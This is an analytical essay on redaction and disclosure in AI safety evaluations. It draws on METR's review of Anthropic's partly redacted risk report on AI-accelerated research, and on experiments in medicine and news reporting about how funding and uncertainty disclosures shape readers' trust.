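METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and quoted the company's aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. As a result, METR said, the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

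In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

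The safety reason is plausible but hard to separate from the commercial one. A method that would speed up a rival is valuable to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers cannot tell how much the company would have removed for safety alone. An independent reviewer who had read the full report could sort the redactions by reason and publish the proportions.

Readers can still conclude that Anthropic's models were probably improving faster than before, at least on tasks with clear answers. In its main analysis of test scores, METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave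 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the increase in pace is much harder to check. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Outsiders can't test the 80% estimate because they lack some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so readers with less information should not be very confident either way.

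The public version was still useful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public one that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But that threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its pace, so her conclusion rests partly on her colleagues' judgement.

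### Omissions that nobody marks

A company can also mislead readers by publishing a more confident version of its own view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and found that the public one understated the acceleration overall. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reported this.

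*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public and private descriptions of the speed-up from AI. In public, Anthropic called it significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The usual reasons for secrecy don't seem to justify leaving out that last remark, because it describes the company's uncertainty and not its methods. The remark is a limitation, and the Frontier Model Forum would make limitations public.

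A report can rely on secret evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had no redactions for METR to comment on but relied substantially on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. The report gave only summaries of the results, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

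### What a redaction notice should contain

A redaction notice should cover everything important that the authors withheld, including evidence that never appeared in a draft. For each kind of material, it should state:

1. **What it was.** "Test requests" or "training costs" is usually specific enough.
2. **Who removed it.** Readers should know whether the evaluator chose to leave it out or the developer insisted.
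3. **Why.** Danger, protecting the test and trade secrets need separate entries. If two reasons apply, the notice should say whether each would have been enough alone.
4. **Who has seen it.** A conclusion is easier to trust if someone independent of the developer has read the hidden evidence.
5. **Whether the conclusion depends on it.** If it does, readers also need to know whether the missing evidence makes the result look better or worse.

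METR's notice for the Anthropic assessment does well on most of these points but gives one general reason for all the redactions. A notice can be much shorter when little is redacted. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed three redactions in a forum comment: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none had affected the conclusions.

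If an outside evaluator had tested Halden AI's filter with the 500 requests, its notice could read:

> We left out the wording of all 500 requests because they describe steps towards a biological weapon. Our conclusion that the filter meets the 2% limit depends on these requests, which Halden AI and a government institute have read. Halden AI removed two paragraphs about the filter's design to protect a trade secret. Only we and the company have read these paragraphs, and they do not affect our conclusion. We kept back another 100 requests for next year's test, and nobody outside our team has seen these requests. The filter let one through, which is consistent with our main result.

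## How disclosure affects readers' trust

Readers who learn that Halden AI paid an evaluator will probably trust the evaluator's report less. A good disclosure should raise or lower readers' trust to match the strength of the evidence, but most experiments on the subject measure only whether trust rose or fell.

### How far a disclosure should move belief

Suppose a reader gives Halden AI's new model even odds of being safe, and an evaluator then passes it. Any evaluator would pass 90% of safe models, but a strict one would also pass 20% of unsafe models, and a lenient one 50%. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, the strict evaluator would pass 90 safe and 20 unsafe, so its pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 90/110, or 82%. The lenient evaluator would pass 90 safe and 50 unsafe, so its pass raises the chance only to 90/140, or 64%.

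A reader who doesn't know which evaluator did the work, and thinks the two equally likely, should settle on 72%. If the evaluators paid by developers were always the lenient ones, the disclosure "Halden AI paid us" should lower that figure to 64%, and a credible statement that the evaluator had no ties should raise it to 82%. A reader who ignores the paid report and goes back to 50% has overreacted.

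A financial tie can also make a negative result more convincing. An evaluator eager to please might pass 98% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones. If this evaluator fails a model, the chance that the model is safe drops to about 4%, compared with 11% if the strict evaluator fails it.

The right adjustment also depends on what the reader believed beforehand:

| Belief that the model is safe, before the test | After a pass from the strict evaluator | After a pass from the lenient evaluator |
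|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 82% | 64% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

Someone who already trusts the company has little reason to care who paid, while for a sceptic the answer changes the result by half.

Readers of a real funding statement learn that the evaluator may have been lenient, but they have to guess whether it was and by how much, because the statement does not include the 20% or the 50%.

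### Doctors and reviewers who learn who paid

The best-known experiment on funding disclosure is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers gave doctors summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low quality, and named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health, or named no funder. The researchers assigned the 27 resulting versions at random.

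The 269 doctors in the study rightly had more confidence in the better trials. But they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded trial with the same methods, according to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012), a trade-press report. They also rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, according to a summary by NEJM.

Other doctors reacted less to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists. Their average credibility rating was 4.64 for summaries that disclosed company funding and 4.76 for those that did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. They rated positive results less credible (4.29) than negative ones (5.10). *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with three groups of general practitioners, found no evidence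 that funding or conflict of interest statements had a large effect on confidence in a study's conclusions.

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) studied reviewers doing their normal work, whereas the doctors described above were judging summaries for a researcher. Between 2014 and 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent the authors' disclosures to some of its reviewers but not to others. The journal assigned each paper's reviewers alternately to the two groups, so the researchers could compare scores for the same paper. The trial covered 1,480 papers and 838 reviewers.

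Reviewers who received the disclosures gave papers an average of 2.74 on a five-point scale of overall desirability, compared with 2.70 from reviewers who did not. For papers that declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosures and 2.85 without. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so the disclosures lowered scores by very little, if at all. Editors at the journal had said they would need a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision on a paper.

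In a later survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosure remembered seeing it, and most respondents believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. But when the researchers asked 221 reviewers about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected their comments at all.

This is strong evidence about disclosure in general but weaker evidence about disclosure of commercial funding. Of the 525 papers with a declared conflict, only 115 had commercial funding, while 140 had government funding, which few reviewers would hold against an author. Scores for the 115 hardly differed either (2.88 and 2.85), but with so few papers the study could have missed a modest effect. If reviewers at machine-learning conferences behave the same way, NeurIPS's practice of hiding funding statements from them may matter less than it seems.

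Reviewers' scores may also not reflect how readers react later. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles with declared conflicts were cited over two and a half times as often as those without, probably because companies tend to work with better researchers.

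To get round this problem, Leuz and colleagues looked at authors who declared a conflict for the first time after journals tightened their rules in about 2001. They counted citations to an earlier article by the same author, whose quality could not have changed. Citations to these earlier articles fell by up to 7% on average, compared with articles by similar authors who declared nothing. The fall was larger for lesser-known researchers than for famous ones. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it suggests that other researchers do discount work by authors who declare a conflict, though much less than Kesselheim's doctors did.

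### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosure can also change how the person who discloses behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when recipients knew about the conflict.

Cain's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them, the estimators, to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The other students, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

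Estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Advisers also earned money for accurate private estimates of each jar's value, so the researchers could compare the advisers' beliefs with their advice. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser gained from | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's private estimate |
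|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. Advisers who expect the recipient to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The recipients discounted biased advice too little. This fits with another experiment in Cain's thesis, in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The researchers first suggested a figure 50% above or below the truth. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an answer that was too high or too low. The students' answers still moved towards the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. Similarly, someone who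 has read that a filter stops 98% of harmful requests may find it hard to disregard that number after learning who paid for the test.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sah repeated the main one in 2019. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the repeat as successful in an entry of the same name. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, this time about house prices. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed recipients' estimates, accuracy or discounting, but when she combined the two studies, recipients earned less with disclosure than without it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

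In several other experiments, disclosure reduced bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three groups of these. In the first, advisers could build a reputation over several rounds; in the second, recipients could punish bad advice; and in the third, the advisers' profession had a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these experiments were often obviously lying. For example, some knew the true value lay within a narrow range but gave a figure outside it, which feedback then exposed. The original advisers knew only a wide range, so they could always claim an honest mistake.

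Cain is defending his own results here, but the distinction is useful for safety publications. Outsiders can catch an evaluator who misreports a score on a public test. It is much harder to catch one who dishonestly calls a remaining risk "low", because even a later accident would not prove dishonesty. The coin-jar result is therefore a greater concern for broad judgements than for scores. Professional evaluators have more to lose than anonymous students, so the effect on them may be smaller.

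### Admitting uncertainty and limitations

Experiments with the public give authors some reason to expect that admitting limitations won't reduce readers' trust. In *Simplifying Science*, a dissertation about news coverage of cancer research, Jensen (2007) notes that journalists routinely remove caveats and limitations. In an experiment published in 2008, Jensen put limitations into some cancer stories and left them out of others. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story included limitations, especially when the scientists who did the research raised them. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues reported a later experiment with four stories and 1,082 people, in which readers of the more cautious versions were also less fatalistic about cancer.

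The wording of a caveat can affect readers' trust more than its presence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, participants read about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The table shows the wording used for unemployment, but the ratings are averages across all three topics.

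| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,484,000 people were unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The same, with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The same, with a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Giving a numerical range had little effect on readers' trust in the figure and none on their trust in the writers, while the vague statement reduced both. The range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. People who read the vague version thought the figure was much more uncertain than those who saw the range, so they had probably imagined a larger error. A company that writes "more testing is needed" may therefore tell readers less and lose more of their trust than one that writes "the true rate could be as high as 1%".

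The BBC experiment gave a similar result in normal reading conditions. Each of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment was 3.9%, an estimated 3.9%, or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

In one experiment, halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was, although a wider range is a good reason to be less sure. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was large. Safety publications can supply this context by comparing the range with the limit that matters, such as the 2% limit that Halden AI set for its filter.

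Giving a range instead of a single number can lower trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. A forecast of pandemic deaths may alarm readers more than last quarter's unemployment figure, and a forecast of how dangerous AI will become may be more like the forecast of deaths.

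Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested how readers respond when researchers express doubts about their own work. German-speaking participants read an invented interview in which a psychologist discussed one of his old studies. In the second of two experiments, he either expressed some doubts about the findings, said he had none and considered the findings definite, or did not mention the matter. On a six-point scale, readers rated the credibility of his future research at 4.28 when he had doubts, 4.24 when he said nothing and 3.63 when he claimed to have none.

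Compared with silence, self-criticism therefore neither harmed nor helped the psychologist, but denying any doubt did harm him. Self-criticism looked beneficial in the first experiment only because the researchers compared it with denial rather than silence. Altenmüller and colleagues also excluded 105 of the 521 people in that experiment for misunderstanding what the psychologist had said about his doubts or his plans, so the remaining participants were unusually careful readers. Ordinary readers may miss a caveat at least as often as the full group did.

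### Why the results differ

Experiments can exaggerate the effect of a disclosure by making it too noticeable. A doctor who reads several summaries with different funders can guess what the researcher is studying, and knows that doctors are supposed to distrust company money. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment knew the purpose of the study, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). John and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each person read only one summary, and the disclosure did not affect its credibility.

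To affect trust, a disclosure also has to tell readers something new. The Dutch psychiatrists may have already assumed that a company was behind any positive drug trial, so disclosing it would have made no difference to them. Readers also know that OpenAI pays the people who write its model reports. They learn more from a statement that Halden AI supplies a fifth of the money in a fund with a neutral name.

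Some of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Altenmüller and colleagues describe a study in which readers thought a science blogger who admitted a mistake was less expert but more honest. An experimenter could therefore conclude that admitting mistakes harms or helps trust, depending on whether they asked only about expertise or only about honesty.

How people respond to a disclosure also depends on their relationship with the person making it. Patients sometimes feel pressure to follow a doctor's advice after the doctor discloses a conflict of interest, because refusing would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker report that this pressure weakens when people can decline in private. A minister whom an evaluator briefs in person may therefore find it harder to object than someone who reads the safety report at home and can ignore it without offending anyone.

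### What may not carry over to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested how company funding affects trust in AI research, or how any of the three disclosures affects trust in a model report. The closest recent experiments are about writers disclosing that they used AI.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers' average trust score for news articles was 10.26 with no statement about AI use, 10.43 with a one-line statement and 9.94 with a detailed one. The drop came from lifestyle articles, which scored 9.94 without a statement and 9.18 with a detailed one, while scores for political articles hardly changed. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in people and organisations, though less among people who liked AI.

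These results are only a rough guide to funding statements, because readers may dislike AI writing in itself, whereas company money gives them a reason to suspect bias. The experiments do raise the possibility that a long, careful statement reduces trust in authors more than a single line does, even though it gives readers more information.

The evidence on how disclosure affects trust in AI safety research comes from other fields, mostly medicine and news reporting. One difference that could matter is that many readers of safety papers are technical, so they can run a public test themselves and may care less about who paid for it. They cannot check a private test or a redacted report this way, though. The medical reviewers who ignored disclosures were also experts, so expertise may not set readers of safety papers apart.

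Many readers also have strong views about AI companies, whereas the unemployment figures came from an official source that few people hate. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a more divisive subject, immigration, and found that people's attitudes to it did not change how they reacted to uncertainty. But those were attitudes to immigration, not to the organisation that produced the numbers. The reaction to METR's funding suggests that some people will treat even an indirect tie to an AI company as proof of bias.

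Most of the public will never see the original statement, and press summaries may omit it, as the headlines about *Agentic Misalignment* did. Jensen's results apply only when a journalist includes the caveat.

Researchers could easily test AI readers directly. They could write 20 short evaluation reports, plant a serious flaw in ten of them, and randomly decide which readers see a funding statement. If the statement makes them read more carefully, their trust should fall mainly for the flawed reports. If it falls equally for all 20, the statement has made them more suspicious but no better at judging evidence. The coin-jar experiments are unusual in having a right answer like this, because the researchers knew what each jar was worth.

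### Does disclosure discredit sound work?

Some researchers worry that readers will dismiss good studies because of who paid for them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reported that Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that doctors had discounted even large, well-designed trials. BioCentury reported that NEJM's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, agreed that doctors should judge a trial by its design, not its sponsor.

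It is fair to trust a company-funded trial somewhat less than another trial with the same methods, because the company may have left other trials unpublished. John and colleagues note that company-funded trials favour the sponsor more often, even after researchers allow for quality. The doctors' lower ratings for rigour are harder to defend. The summaries described the methods, so the doctors let the funder's name affect their judgement of something they could read for themselves.

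Kesselheim's experiment can't establish whether halving the willingness to prescribe was too much, because the drugs were fictional and had no true effect to compare with. The studies of reviewers and citations suggest that the penalty is much smaller in practice, but it may still be unfair to individuals. A little-known researcher with a small company grant may lose more readers than a famous one with a large grant, even though the larger grant is a better reason for suspicion.

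Authors can limit the loss of trust from disclosing funding by stating what the funder could not influence, as the team that tested the filter in French did. Readers then have less reason to trust the results less on the suspicion that the evaluator was lenient.

### Does it reassure readers too much?

The opposite worry is that a disclosure reassures readers without helping them correct for bias. The clearest example is John's study, in which reviewers felt able to allow for conflicts of interest but did not change their scores. Leuz and colleagues cite research in which disclosure made patients trust a source more. A doctor who mentions that a drug company funds her research may seem honest, or especially knowledgeable about the drug.

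Promises can have a similar effect. In Altenmüller's first experiment, readers trusted the psychologist more when he said he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data, even though he had not yet adopted any. It made no difference whether he planned to adopt some or many. An AI company might also gain trust merely by promising to publish more about its tests next time.

The word "independent" may also reassure people more than it should. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and government testing. It also cites research from other industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible. But a claim can become more credible without being accurate. If a developer hires the lenient evaluator and readers respond as they would to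 the strict one, they will be 82% confident in a model when only 64% confidence is warranted.

Cain and Banker suggest that the most important danger of disclosure may be that organisations disclose conflicts of interest instead of removing them. Halden AI could take a minute to add a sentence saying it paid the evaluator, while finding an unpaid evaluator might take months. If readers and regulators accept the disclosure, the company has no reason to look for an unpaid one.

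Expert readers seem more likely to react too little to disclosure than too much, since the most realistic experiment found almost no reaction. Members of the public who already distrust AI companies may well overreact. Longer funding statements would not solve either problem, because neither group knows the evaluator's error rates.

Researchers could roughly measure those rates by giving an evaluator models with deliberately planted faults and counting how many it passes. Ten faulty models would be too few. If the evaluator passed two of them, the 95% interval for its error rate would run from about 3% to 56%, which includes both the strict evaluator's 20% and the lenient one's 50%. If it passed ten out of 50, the interval would narrow to between 10% and 34%, and a reader could rule out the lenient case. Repeating the test with evaluators the developer pays and evaluators it doesn't pay would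 show how much the payment matters.
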